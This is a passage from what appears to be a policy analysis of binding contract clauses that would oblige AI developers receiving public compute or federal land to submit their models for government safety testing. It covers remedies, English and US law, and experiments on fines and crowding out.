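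English building contracts have a faster procedure that would suit testing. An adjudicator normally decides within 28 days, and both sides follow the decision even if one of them later challenges it in court. Testing disputes are usually narrower than building disputes. They might concern whether the login worked or whether the developer used more than 100,000 chip-hours, so an expert could reasonably decide one in a week.

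> The clause could read, "Either side may ask the Expert named in the Schedule to settle a dispute about access, timing or whether this clause covers a model. The Expert shall decide within 5 working days, and both sides shall follow the decision unless a court overturns it."

The clause should also deal with pressure from another government. The Straits Times describes Washington's 2026 message to developers about the UK institute as a request, and the drafting could depend on whether such pressure is a request or an order.

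> The clause could read, "A request from another government does not suspend these duties, but a legally binding order suspends them for as long as it lasts. The Developer shall tell the Institute about any such order within one working day if the law allows."

### The compute runs out before the test

This wording is of little use if a developer would lose less by breaking the contract than by keeping it. The obvious penalty is for the state to stop supplying compute, but that threat is weakest when the main test falls due, at the end of training, because the developer has already used the compute by then.

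Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer receives 2 million chip-hours worth $2 each, or $4 million. When testing is due, it has 10% of those hours left, worth $0.4 million. Waiting for the test would delay its launch and cost it $1 million in sales. If it refuses the test, the state cuts off its remaining hours and it loses $0.4 million. Refusing is $0.6 million cheaper, so it refuses.

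Now add a duty to repay $3 million after a refusal. The state may not manage to collect, so let *p* be the chance that it does. Refusing now costs the developer $0.4 million plus, on average, *p* times $3 million. This is more than the $1 million cost of delay when

0.4 + 3*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.2.

Refusal is therefore unprofitable once the chance of enforcement, *p*, exceeds 20%. More generally, it is unprofitable when *p* exceeds (*D* − *R*) / *F*, where *D* is the cost of delay, *R* is the value of the remaining compute and *F* is the repayment.

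The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The example treats the loss of the remaining compute as certain. If the state is no more likely to cut off the compute than to collect the repayment, *p* has to exceed about 29%. The example also leaves out bad publicity, which would make refusal less attractive, and the chance that the testers find a serious flaw, which would make compliance less attractive.

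The cost of delay matters most. If waiting cost the developer $5 million, even certain repayment would not deter it from refusing, because refusal would cost it only $3.4 million. Under these terms, a state that gives a company $4 million of compute can't take back much more than $4 million. Repayment could therefore influence a startup or a mid-sized company, but it would have little effect on a frontier developer that loses millions of dollars with each day of delay.

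Land and power are different because a tenant needs its site for years after any one model is finished, so the state's threat of eviction doesn't weaken as training proceeds. But evicting the owner of a billion-dollar data centre over one late test is so drastic that the tenant may not believe the state would do it. A lease would need a smaller penalty, such as extra rent for every day that an untested model is on sale.

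Testing during training would also help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests running evaluations during training as well as after it, to catch threats earlier. If the developer in the example had to submit a half-trained model, it would still have $2 million of compute to lose, so a $1 million delay would be worth accepting. But a half-trained model may lack the abilities that most need testing, so an early test can't replace the one after training.

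### Comparing the remedies

The table shows what each of four remedies would need to achieve in the example if it were the only one added to the loss of remaining compute, assuming courts would uphold all four.

| Remedy | What would make refusal a bad deal | Main weakness | Cost to a small developer that complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of compute | Holding back just over 25% of the hours until the test ends | The developer must still want the hours after training | It can't train the model with those hours; renting as many elsewhere costs about $1 million |
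| Repayment | $3 million, with more than a 20% chance of collection | The developer may have no money left | Nothing at first, but a possible $3 million debt may put off investors |
| Deposit | Just over $0.6 million, which the developer is certain to lose | Too small to matter to a rich company | About $90,000 a year if its capital costs 15% a year |
| Exclusion from later awards | More than a 15% chance of otherwise winning another $4 million award | No effect on a developer that has outgrown public compute | Nothing, unless the state excludes it by mistake |

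Staged release is the easiest to enforce because the state only has to keep what it already has. Under the Energy Department's template, money for later milestones depends on the department's approval of earlier ones, and if the company breaches the agreement, the department can keep whatever it hasn't yet paid out. But holding back a quarter of the compute is a heavy burden on a startup that applied for it because it couldn't afford to rent chips, while a large company could rent the missing hours.

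Repayment costs an honest developer the least cash, and the same template already lets the department take back a payment if a project poses serious foreign-influence risks that nobody can reduce enough. It works worst against companies with little money, including the startups for which the sum would otherwise be large enough to matter. If the developer in the example had only $1 million, the state could collect at most that, and the necessary chance of enforcement would rise from 20% to 60%.

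A deposit avoids that problem because the state holds the money from the start, and the developer has to sue if it thinks the state kept the money wrongly. But $0.6 million could pay several engineers for a year. A bank guarantee would tie up less cash, although a bank may not offer one to a young company without collateral. Exclusion requires no money, but it is harshest on a university spin-off that has no other source of compute.

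Combining mild remedies works better than making one of them severe. Suppose the developer thinks it has a 10% chance of winning another $4 million award, so being excluded with certainty would cost it $0.4 million on average. Adding that exclusion to a $3 million repayment duty lowers the necessary chance of collecting the repayment from 20% to about 7%. For small developers, a sensible package would be exclusion for a fixed period and a duty to repay up to the value of the compute they used, with no deposit. A funder could also ask richer companies for a deposit.

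> For example, the clause could say, "If the Developer releases a model in breach of this clause, the Funder may withhold all unused Public Chip-Hours and refuse the Developer further awards for three years. The Developer shall also repay the value of the Public Chip-Hours it used to train that model."

### Duties that outlast the compute

None of these remedies would work if the duty to test ended with the supply of compute. The developer could use the last of its compute and release the model the next day, with no obligations left. A right to end the contract on 30 days' notice, which the Energy Department's template gives both sides, creates the same gap. The testing and repayment duties have to survive both the last use of the compute and the end of the contract.

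A testing clause also has to apply after the model moves to other machines. A developer could do 90% of its training on a public supercomputer, copy the weights to a commercial cloud and finish there. It might then argue that the model it released was a new one, trained privately. Even under the broad wording of Biden's order, a developer could dispute whether the order covered a later version that had never been on the site. Wording that covers any model derived from the publicly trained weights would avoid this dispute. The clause should also cover distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's answers, because the new model can acquire many of the old one's abilities without sharing any of its weights.

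Selling the model would open another gap. The template forbids either side to transfer the agreement without the other's written consent, but that doesn't cover a developer that sells only the model. The clause should therefore make the seller get the buyer's promise to submit the model for testing. A data-centre owner would need a similar duty to get that promise from its customers. The template already has a similar requirement for companies that pass on money to other organisations, which must require those organisations to give reasonable access to facilities.

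> The clause could read, "This clause applies to any model whose weights derive wholly or partly from training on Public Compute, wherever the Developer finishes it, and to any model trained mainly on the outputs of such a model. It continues for 24 months after the Developer last uses Public Compute, even if this agreement ends sooner. The Developer must not transfer such a model to anyone who has not accepted the same duties in writing."

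The 24-month limit is a compromise. A shorter period would tempt a developer to hold back a finished model until the duty expired, though few would wait two years while competitors released better ones. With no end date, a company that once used a few weeks of public computer time could owe the state a test of every later model built on that early work.

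## Would a contract make the promise harder to break?

A contract would make a testing promise somewhat harder to break, mostly because the state could stop supplying compute and because everyone could tell when a developer was in breach. Courts would add less than one might expect from a binding contract, because they can't easily calculate damages for a missed test and they work slowly. The arrangement also depends on the government wanting the test to happen. No court appears to have ruled on a clause like this, so the legal evidence comes from disputes about other things, including car parks, security guards and HIV programmes.

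### Three ways a promise can be hard

In *The Concept of Legalization*, a paper on international law, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) judged how "hard" a commitment is by its obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far it legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts, have to interpret it and settle disputes.

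How binding an agreement is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a judge can each vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water was binding and quite precise, but it gave judges almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was fairly precise and expressly not binding. These are agreements between states, so applying the same three measures to a company's promise is an analogy, but it works well enough for a rough score.

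| Promise | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda of 2024, as NIST described them | Low | Low: "major new models", no number of days | None announced |
| 2025 lease term: duty to sign a memorandum | High | High: the tenant has signed or it hasn't | High: the courts |
| 2025 lease term: duty to submit models under that memorandum | Low, unless the lease repeated it | Low | Low |
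| Testing clause with the wording suggested above | Fairly high | High on models, access and dates | High: a named expert, then the courts |

The lease term from Biden's order needs two rows because its legally binding part and its useful part were different duties. The testing clause scores below the maximum for obligation because it has exceptions, such as being suspended by a binding order from another government. Abbott and colleagues rank promises with escape clauses below unconditional ones. The three published British memoranda would come last on obligation because they say explicitly that they are not legally binding.

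Abbott and colleagues give precision the least weight of the three, because a strong court can work out what a vague rule means over time, as American courts have done with antitrust law. Courts can't be relied on to do the same for testing clauses, because the process takes many cases over many years and few testing disputes would reach a judge. Precision therefore deserves more weight here than in their ranking.

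A high score also doesn't show that anyone will keep the promise. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether harder commitments change behaviour, a question they thought needed more study. They observed that states choose the wording of their agreements with great care, which suggests that governments believe the difference between harder and softer commitments matters. The British memoranda include the words "not legally binding", presumably because the lawyers who drafted them believed this too.

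### What a court could order

Suppose a developer releases a model without the promised test and the model turns out to be harmless. The state has lost a report, and an English court would probably award it a token sum. If the model instead helps someone attack a hospital, there is a real loss, but the state would have to prove that the missed test caused it, by showing that the testers would have found the flaw and that the developer would have fixed it. It is especially hard to show that the developer would have fixed the flaw if a clause lets it reject every finding.

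A court can also order a company to do what it promised. The UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) explains that judges ordinarily refuse such an order when damages would be adequate, and that the injured side must, at a minimum, have a legitimate interest beyond money. The usual examples are land and ships, because no two are alike. A government that wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon has this kind of interest, so the difficulty of pricing its loss, which would defeat a claim for damages, supports its request for an order.

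A court order would have to come before the model's release. English courts are generally more willing to stop a company from doing something it promised not to do than to supervise it while it does something it promised to do. The contract should therefore include a promise not to release the model until the testing period has ended. A judge can hear an urgent request to enforce such a promise within days. But the judge will usually require the ministry to pay for the delay if it later loses the case, and a week's delay to a popular model could cost more than the whole compute award, so a cautious ministry might not make the request.

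### How large a penalty English law allows

The parties could avoid the pricing problem by agreeing in advance what the developer will pay for a breach. English courts refuse to enforce such a term if it is a penalty, leaving the state with ordinary damages. Under the test in *Cavendish*, a term is a penalty if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise performed. The judges upheld the terms in both disputes decided in that case, one about the sale of an advertising group and the other about an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park.

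The UK Supreme Court has accepted that an interest in performance can be wider than compensation, which helps a testing clause. Under older case law, lawyers tended to ask whether the sum payable for breach was a genuine estimate of the loss, and a testing clause could hardly have met that standard. The court drew on a 1904 case in which the House of Lords upheld a charge of £500 for every week that a shipbuilder was late in delivering warships to the Spanish government. Spain's loss from the delay was about as hard to estimate in money as a government's loss from an untested model.

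The judges also saw nothing wrong with a term meant to deter. But the sum a court will allow depends on the state's interest, and it can differ greatly from the sum needed to deter, which depends on what the developer gains by releasing early. A duty to repay the value of the compute, as in the earlier example, looks easy to defend. A $50 million charge on $4 million of compute, set that high because a rich developer would ignore anything smaller, is riskier. The government might win by arguing that finding a dangerous flaw is worth more than $50 million.

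Courts would be more likely to enforce an agreed remedy for breaking the promise if the parties had negotiated the contract. They presume that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of a fair remedy. That presumption would protect a lease negotiated with Google more than it would protect terms that a startup accepted with a click.

Careful drafting can keep a charge outside the penalty rule, which covers only payments for breaking a contract. A contract could set one price for compute if the developer submits its model for testing and a higher price if it doesn't, without imposing a duty to submit. A developer that paid the higher price would not have broken the contract. However, judges look at the substance of such a term and not just its label. This approach also makes testing optional for any developer that can afford the higher price, which defeats the purpose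 of a binding promise.

A landlord's right to end a lease follows a different rule. It cannot count as a penalty, but a court can let the tenant keep the lease, normally if the tenant eventually does what it promised and pays compensation. A tenant that released a model in March and submitted it for testing in June would therefore have a reasonable chance of keeping its data centre. But late testing is worth much less, and the landlord could argue that nothing the tenant did in June could remedy the breach.

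### When a missed test becomes fraud

The US False Claims Act provides a much harsher remedy when companies deceive the government to get its money. A company that knowingly submits a false claim owes three times the government's loss plus a civil penalty. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf. Mann reports in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud* that contractors call them bounty hunters. An engineer who knew that her employer had hidden an untested release could bring a case even if no official wanted to.

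A claim for payment can be false because of what it leaves out. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a mental health clinic in Massachusetts. Her parents learned that few of the clinic's staff were licensed to provide counselling. The clinic had billed the public insurer Medicaid using codes for particular services, without disclosing the lack of licences. The court held unanimously that such a claim can be false, at least when it makes specific statements about the service and the undisclosed violation makes them misleading half-truths.

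The same reasoning might apply to a developer that asks for its next 200,000 chip-hours while hiding an untested release. But it isn't clear that a request for computer time counts as a claim. The U.S. Code (2010) defines a claim under this act as a request for "money or property", and time on a supercomputer looks more like a service. A separate part of the U.S. Code, which lets agencies pursue false claims themselves, is a better fit because it covers requests for "property, services, or money". A request for a cash grant to rent chips would fit either definition.

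The request would also need to contain a statement that was misleading because of what the developer left out. A request for more hours alone may not be enough, because courts disagree about whether every request for payment implies that the company has followed the rules. A funder can avoid that dispute by requiring the developer to certify, each time it asks for more compute, that it has submitted every model the clause covers.

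The violation must also be material, meaning that it would matter to the government's decision to pay. *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) found that many courts ask whether the broken requirement went to the essence of the bargain. One appeals court thought a medical practice's lapsed corporate registration was too peripheral to be material, but thought it common sense that the government would care whether the guards it was paying for in Iraq could shoot accurately.

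A missed test might or might not be material. If the state awarded the compute for drug discovery, the developer will argue that testing was paperwork, like the registration. The state could strengthen its case by writing into the contract that it supplies the compute partly in exchange for knowledge about the model's risks, but calling a term a condition of payment doesn't automatically make it material.

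The company must also have acted knowingly. Benedetto and colleagues describe a 2023 ruling that knowledge depends on what the company actually believed. A developer that thought the clause covered its update and kept quiet could not escape liability just because its lawyers later found a reading that excused it.

A repayment duty would give the government another way to hold developers liable. The act also covers anyone who "knowingly conceals" an obligation to pay the government (*31 U.S.C. § 3729 False Claims*). If the clause required repayment after an untested release, a developer that hid the release to avoid repaying could be liable even if it never asked for another hour of compute. This approach would also suit leases, where the tenant pays the government and so makes few claims for money. A lease could charge extra rent while an untested model is on sale.

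A developer might also lie by signing a testing clause that it already plans to ignore. Covington's *The Essence of the Bargain* (2026) describes the Supreme Court's decision in *Kousisis*, which held that someone who wins a contract through material lies can be guilty of fraud even if the victim suffers no net economic loss. Prosecutors therefore wouldn't have to put a dollar value on the missed test. They would still have to prove that the developer planned to ignore the clause when it signed, and a developer that signed in good faith but changed its mind a year later wouldn't have committed this kind of fraud.

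All of these rules punish deception, so they don't apply to a developer that openly refuses to hand over its model. The refusal breaks the contract, but the government can still only cut off compute and ask for the money it is owed.

### Conditions that reach too far

An American agency can't attach whatever conditions it likes to public benefits. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law in which Congress offered billions of dollars to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad and required most recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court repeated the general rule that anyone who objects to a funding condition can decline the funds, even if the condition affects their speech. But it struck down this condition by six votes to two, holding that the government may define what it is paying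 for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

Two older cases help show where the limit is. The court had struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal money, because a station with 1% federal funding couldn't use the other 99% to air its opinions. It had upheld a ban on promoting abortion within federally funded family-planning projects, because the clinics could still promote it through separate projects.

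A clause that covers only models trained on public compute resembles the family-planning rule, because the developer can still train its next model on its own chips and release it whenever it wants. A clause that required a company to submit every model it ever made in return for a few weeks of supercomputer time would be more like the ban on editorials. The term in Biden's order fell between the two, since it covered models that a company had trained elsewhere and only ran or stored on the federal site.

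Justice Scalia, who dissented, would have allowed any condition relevant to the programme's purpose. He called the anti-prostitution policy a "reasonable price of admission" and pointed out that money is fungible, so a grant for one activity frees a group's other money for activities that undermine it. Compute is fungible too, since a developer that gets free chip-hours for one model can use more of its own on another. This is the best argument for a broad clause. The majority rejected Scalia's reasoning because the government had not shown that federal money would replace private money.

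### Whether a delay restricts speech

These limits apply only if releasing a model is speech, and the courts don't seem to have settled that. A developer would point out that American appeals courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to study looks similar. If it is speech, a duty to wait 25 working days resembles a prior restraint, an official control on speech before publication, which American judges distrust more than punishment afterwards. The developer could add that a duty to explain in writing why it did not address a finding forces it to speak.

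The government would reply that the wait is the same length regardless of what the model's output contains, and that it ends whether or not the testers like what they find. The testers check whether the model can break into a computer or help make a pathogen, which is more like crash-testing a car than censoring a book. A written answer to a test report requires facts and reasons, whereas the HIV groups had to profess a belief, which troubled the court in 2013.

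The government could also cite a 1980 Supreme Court decision against Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who had promised by contract to submit his writings to the agency before publishing them, then published a book about Vietnam without doing so. The Court enforced the promise and gave the government his profits, even though the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. The justices recognised that nobody could measure the government's loss. But a developer could argue that its case is different, because Snepp held a position of trust with access to classified information, and a company that rents federal land usually does not.

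The free-speech objection seems weak when the model is a paid service and the penalty is a loss of compute. It is much stronger when the government asks a judge to forbid the publication of open weights. A funder could reduce this legal risk by giving up the right to seek court orders for open-weight models, but early testing matters most for these models.

Foreign developers may have less protection. In a 2020 sequel to the HIV case, the court ruled that foreign organisations don't have the same First Amendment rights, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International II*. British human rights law protects free expression but allows proportionate restrictions for reasons such as public safety, and a five-week delay would probably be easier to defend.

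### What section 3(c) rules out

An American opponent of testing clauses would probably begin with section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. Under the Federal Register text, nothing "in this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reads the order as disclaiming any authority to create such requirements.

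Section 3(c) of the order provides only that section 3 is not a source of authority. It doesn't forbid an agency from using authority it has from somewhere else. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws, which would include the Energy Department's power to lease land. If the department wrote a testing clause into a lease, it would be using that power and would not need section 3. Section 2 also has officials look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws, and section 3(c) does not cover conditions on those grants.

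An official might still wonder whether a testing clause is something the President meant to avoid. "Mandatory" poorly describes a duty that a developer can avoid by declining the compute. The clause also differs from a driving licence, which everyone needs to drive on public roads, because a developer that turns down a federal site can build elsewhere and release what it likes. "Preclearance" implies that someone must approve the model, but under the wording suggested earlier, the developer may release it once the period ends, regardless of the report's findings. If the institute had a veto, the clause would be a form of preclearance, though one the developer had agreed to.

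This argument gets weaker as developers have fewer alternatives. If federal land became the only practical place to find a gigawatt of electricity, and every lease had the clause, a developer could refuse it only by giving up on frontier models. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, similarly worries that the order's own voluntary scheme "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Federal sites are nowhere near that important yet, so a condition that developers can avoid by declining the compute still falls outside the words of section 3(c).

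Even if that reading is wrong, a developer could not use the order to strike out the clause, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The obstacle is more political than legal. The order's opening section condemns "overly burdensome regulation", and officials who think the President dislikes mandatory testing will hesitate to write it into a lease.

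### A government that would rather not enforce

The main objection is that a contract makes the promise harder to break only if the party entitled to enforce it is willing to do so. Here, that party may want the model released quickly. A minister may have announced the data centre in person. The armed forces may be waiting to use the model, or officials may fear that a five-week delay will help China. The Energy Department wants its sites built and its rent paid, and would gain little from fighting a tenant over a test that another department runs.

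The state can waive the clause, and normally nobody else can enforce it. Each waiver can also make the clause harder to enforce later. If a funder has overlooked two untested releases, an English court may require it to give reasonable notice before it insists on testing the third. In the United States, the law blog Notice & Comment quotes the court's view in *Escobar* that when the government pays in full despite knowing of a violation, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. Each missed test the government overlooks would therefore make it harder to bring a false-claims case over the next one. A private whistleblower could still sue, but the government can ask the court to dismiss the case.

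A contract can't prevent waivers, but it can make them awkward. It could make a waiver valid only if a named official signs it, gives reasons and publishes it within ten days. Giving the testing institute its own right to enforce the clause is less useful than it sounds, because both institutes belong to government departments and would rarely sue against their ministers' wishes.

The opposite danger is that the government enforces the contract too eagerly and for the wrong reasons. A department that can cut off a company's compute over a late form could use that power to pressure the company in an unrelated dispute. The outside expert in the suggested wording would protect the developer against an invented breach, but not against selective enforcement of real ones.

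### Tests that go out of date

Another objection is that a contract would lock in tests that need to keep changing. The wording suggested earlier mostly avoids this, because it sets requirements for access and dates but leaves the choice of tests to the institute. The numbers are most likely to become outdated. As chips and training methods improve, 100,000 chip-hours will produce a more capable model each year, so a threshold that seems sensible in 2026 could miss dangerous models in 2029.

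Governments have dealt with this in international agreements by separating the duty from the details. Abbott and colleagues describe how governments signed a binding but vague convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and added a precise protocol two years later. A compute contract could likewise fix the duty to submit models and put the threshold and the forms of access in a schedule that the institute may revise once a year. Developers would reasonably want limits on that power, such as a maximum testing period that the institute can't extend by itself, so that they know what they are agreeing to.

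A promise with a precise number can also be weaker than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may slow them down, but a limit of 55 won't. Similarly, a developer that used to give testers six weeks could read "at least 25 working days" as permission to give them only five weeks.

### What remains if nobody sues

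Most contracts never reach a court, and a testing clause could be useful even if the government never enforced it. It would create a record of whether the institute had a working login 25 working days before release. A later government could use that record when deciding who gets the next award. A lender could use it too, since loan agreements often require borrowers to disclose breaches of important contracts.

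A contract also stays in force after the people who signed it leave. A memorandum depends heavily on goodwill between a few executives and officials, and the US institute alone lost two directors in 2026. A contract binds the company, so a new chief executive who thinks testing is a waste of time still has to negotiate a way out of it. The same applies to the state. If a company had signed a lease with a testing term before Trump revoked Biden's order, the revocation alone would not have removed the term.

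A contract would also change how people inside the company argue about skipping a test. Abbott and colleagues observe that once a commitment is law, the parties have to argue about its text and purpose, and can no longer acceptably argue from their interests alone. An executive who wants to skip a voluntary test only has to persuade colleagues that the launch is urgent. Under a contract, the company's lawyers would have to find an exception or advise the company to break the agreement, and many lawyers would put their objections in writing.

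These effects are plausible but modest, and a company in a close race might accept all of them to launch a month earlier. They would mostly disappear if the dates stayed secret, because a developer that skips a test and a government that allows it have the same reason to keep quiet.

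## Would a contract weaken goodwill?

A testing clause is unlikely to reduce the access it requires, because the developer would owe that access regardless of goodwill. But it could reduce voluntary help, such as an engineer's frank account of where a model is weak. In experiments, people have sometimes done less of something useful after being paid to do it, fined for not doing it or set a minimum, though later studies have weakened or contradicted several of the best-known results. Research on companies mostly finds that contracts and trust go together. Nobody appears to have tested any of this on AI developers, so the evidence comes from parents, students, householders and commercial suppliers.

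### What a developer gives beyond access

Developers already voluntarily give the institutes much more than access to their models, including safeguard designs, lists of known weaknesses, early prototypes and their engineers' time. Fixing the problems that testing finds is also voluntary, since NIST describes what follows from its agreements as "voluntary product improvements".

A contract can require some of this cooperation. An outsider could check whether the developer had delivered each item on the list suggested earlier. Staff time is harder to secure, because an engineer who must answer questions by a deadline can give prompt but useless answers. Candour is harder still, because only the developer knows whether it has kept quiet about a weakness the testers never asked about.

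If a contract weakened goodwill, the state would therefore mostly risk losing staff effort, candour and early prototypes. Even if a clause secured 25 working days with a model, the state might learn less than it does now if the developer stopped explaining the model.

### How a reward or a penalty can backfire

Economists have several explanations for crowding out. The simplest is that money changes what people think they are doing. A parent who collects a child late is imposing on a teacher and may feel bad about it. If the parent pays for the extra half hour, it starts to look like a service they can buy without feeling guilty.

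Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, explain it by what an agent infers from an offer. In their model, a principal (someone who wants a job done) knows more about the job than the agent who will do it. If the principal offers a large bonus, the agent may reasonably conclude that the job is unpleasant, or that the principal doubts the agent's ability. The economist Bolle summarises the implication for prices by saying that people take a higher price as a sign of lower value.

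An agent can learn from an incentive only if the principal knows something the agent doesn't. A developer knows far more than a ministry about how much trouble testing causes, so it would learn little about that from a generous offer of compute. It would learn more from a harsh penalty, which suggests that officials expect it to cheat.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) describes an agent with several tasks and limited time. If an employer pays for the task it can measure, the agent takes effort away from the others even without feeling any resentment, as when a teacher whose pay depends on test scores stops encouraging curiosity. When an important task is impossible to measure, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage.

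That argument applies to companies as well as people. A developer subject to a repayment clause will make sure that the testers' login works on the agreed day, but it may do so by reassigning staff who used to talk to the testers.

### A fine that doubled lateness

The most famous evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for four weeks. They then had six of the centres, chosen at random, charge 10 shekels (a little under $3) for each child whose parent came ten or more minutes late. The fine was low compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. The centres dropped it after 12 weeks, and the researchers kept counting for another four.

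| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini lean towards an explanation based on information, though many people attribute the result to guilt. The parents' contract gave a closing time but did not specify the consequence of missing it, so parents may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child.

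In the model for this explanation, some owners can expel a child and others can only charge a fine, and parents don't know which kind they have. An owner who introduces a fine reveals that she is the second kind. Parents then test her by coming later and later, see that nothing else happens, and keep coming late. They still know which kind of owner she is after she cancels the fine.

The testing memoranda resemble the original day-care contract, since no public version specifies a consequence for breaking the agreement. A developer that skipped a test today couldn't know whether it would face nothing, a hostile hearing, the loss of government business or a new law. If a clause required a $3 million repayment, the developer would know the contractual penalty, and a rich one might decide it could afford to pay.

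However, governments can impose more kinds of severe consequences than a day-care owner can. The Trump administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model in 2026 without needing a testing contract, so developers could not safely assume that repayment was the worst that could happen. A funder could preserve some of the useful uncertainty by stating in the contract that the agreed penalties do not limit its other powers. Developers would reasonably object, because one benefit of a contract is knowing what consequences they could face.

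The result has not held up in every study. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues gave workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, written scenarios based on the day-care study. The fine made people expect to be late less often, and the researchers did not find the change in moral attitudes that the original study had led them to look for. This was not a strict replication, because people can easily say they would be punctual and may be bad at predicting how they would react to a fine. But the original study covered only ten centres in one part of one city. Gneezy and Rustichini did not expect every fine to have the effect they found, and thought it easy to imagine that a very large one would have stopped lateness altogether.

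### Paying people to accept a burden

A compute contract both rewards and threatens the developer, so experiments with payments are at least as relevant as experiments with fines. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, then asked them again with compensation offered. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The size of the payment made no difference.

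Asking the same people twice may have exaggerated the drop, since someone who has just agreed to a waste site for nothing might wonder why the researcher is now offering money. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, avoided this problem in a much larger experiment, which asked about 7,000 German households how they would vote on new overhead power lines in their neighbourhood. Each household was randomly assigned to hear of no compensation, a payment to its community, or a payment to itself, with payments of either kind set at €100, €250 or €500 a year per household. The personal payment lowered support, while the community payment, which German law reserves for nature conservation and the landscape, had no detectable effect.

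They describe a resident as choosing a level of support, *s*, to maximise

*u*(*s*) = *p*(*s*)(*b* − *e* + *r*) + *m*(*s*, *r*) − *c*(*s*).

Here *p* is the chance that the line goes ahead, *b* the resident's benefit from it, *e* the harm it does, *r* the payment, *m* the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty and *c* the trouble of giving support. A larger payment makes success more attractive, which encourages support, but it also reduces the satisfaction that each extra bit of support brings. Support falls if the second effect is larger. Simora and colleagues also assume that raising the payment reduces support only when the payment is small, and increases support above some threshold.

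The compute in a typical award might be worth millions to a startup, presumably well above any such threshold, so the award should make the startup more willing to sign. But the award would not grow if the startup gave the testers more help than the clause required, so it adds no incentive to provide that extra help. If the award also makes helping less satisfying, the startup could sign the contract but give less extra help than it would have without the award.

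Simora and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, that the offer of money alerted residents to the harm the lines might do. That would not apply to developers, who already know how testing might harm them. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) also found the opposite result on the original subject, nuclear waste. In their randomised choice experiment, reported in *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, economic incentives reduced free riding, meaning the wish to enjoy nuclear power while someone else lives near the waste. The version published in 2024 combined the incentives with a local referendum. Having a vote may make a payment feel less like a bribe, and a developer has a similar choice because it can turn the compute down.

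The experiments suggest that an incentive can destroy some goodwill and still produce more cooperation overall. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polania-Reyes, 2012) reviewed fifty of them and found that crowding out was common. Crowding in, where an incentive strengthens people's willingness to help, also occurred, but less often. Many of the incentives the review counted as crowding out still worked, but less well than they would have on purely selfish people.

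The design of an incentive seems to matter a good deal. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that well-designed fines and subsidies can keep crowding out small or even reverse it. *Crowding-in, crowding-out and over-crowding* (Perino, Panzone and Swanson, 2011) reports a supermarket experiment on climate-friendly food in which carbon labels and outright bans strengthened shoppers' own motivation, while a subsidy presented openly as an intervention did less to strengthen it. People may be less offended by a firm rule than by a payment meant to change their behavior.

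### Minimums and distrust

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) studied a compulsory minimum, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a testing clause. One student got 120 points and could pass any number of them to a partner, who received double that number. The partner could first require a minimum. When the minimum was 10 points, students gave 17.5 on average, compared with 23 when their partner set no minimum. When the minimum was 20, the two groups gave about the same, because the rule prevented the small gifts that had lowered the average.

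Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people, in a paper also called *Hidden Costs of Control*. They largely confirmed that control makes people less willing to contribute, but this loss was usually too small to outweigh the gain from setting a minimum.

If developers behaved like these students, a weak clause would be the worst kind. A developer required only to provide a login would infer that the state distrusted it, and the state would gain almost nothing in return. If the contract listed more of what the testers must receive, testing would depend less on the developer's goodwill.

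Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes another experiment, in which Malhotra and Murnighan tested what happens when a contract is removed. One player received $8 and could keep it or hand it to a partner. If the player handed it over, it became $24, and the partner could either split the money equally or keep $20 of it. Some pairs played four rounds without contracts. In others, the first player learned that the partner had chosen a binding contract, then learned after two rounds that the partner now refused one.

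All the players trusted their partner when they had the contract, but only about 40% did after it was removed. About 86% of the players who never had a contract trusted their partner at the start, and they did not become less trusting in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan think people with a contract credit it for their partner's good behaviour, and so never find out whether the partner is trustworthy.

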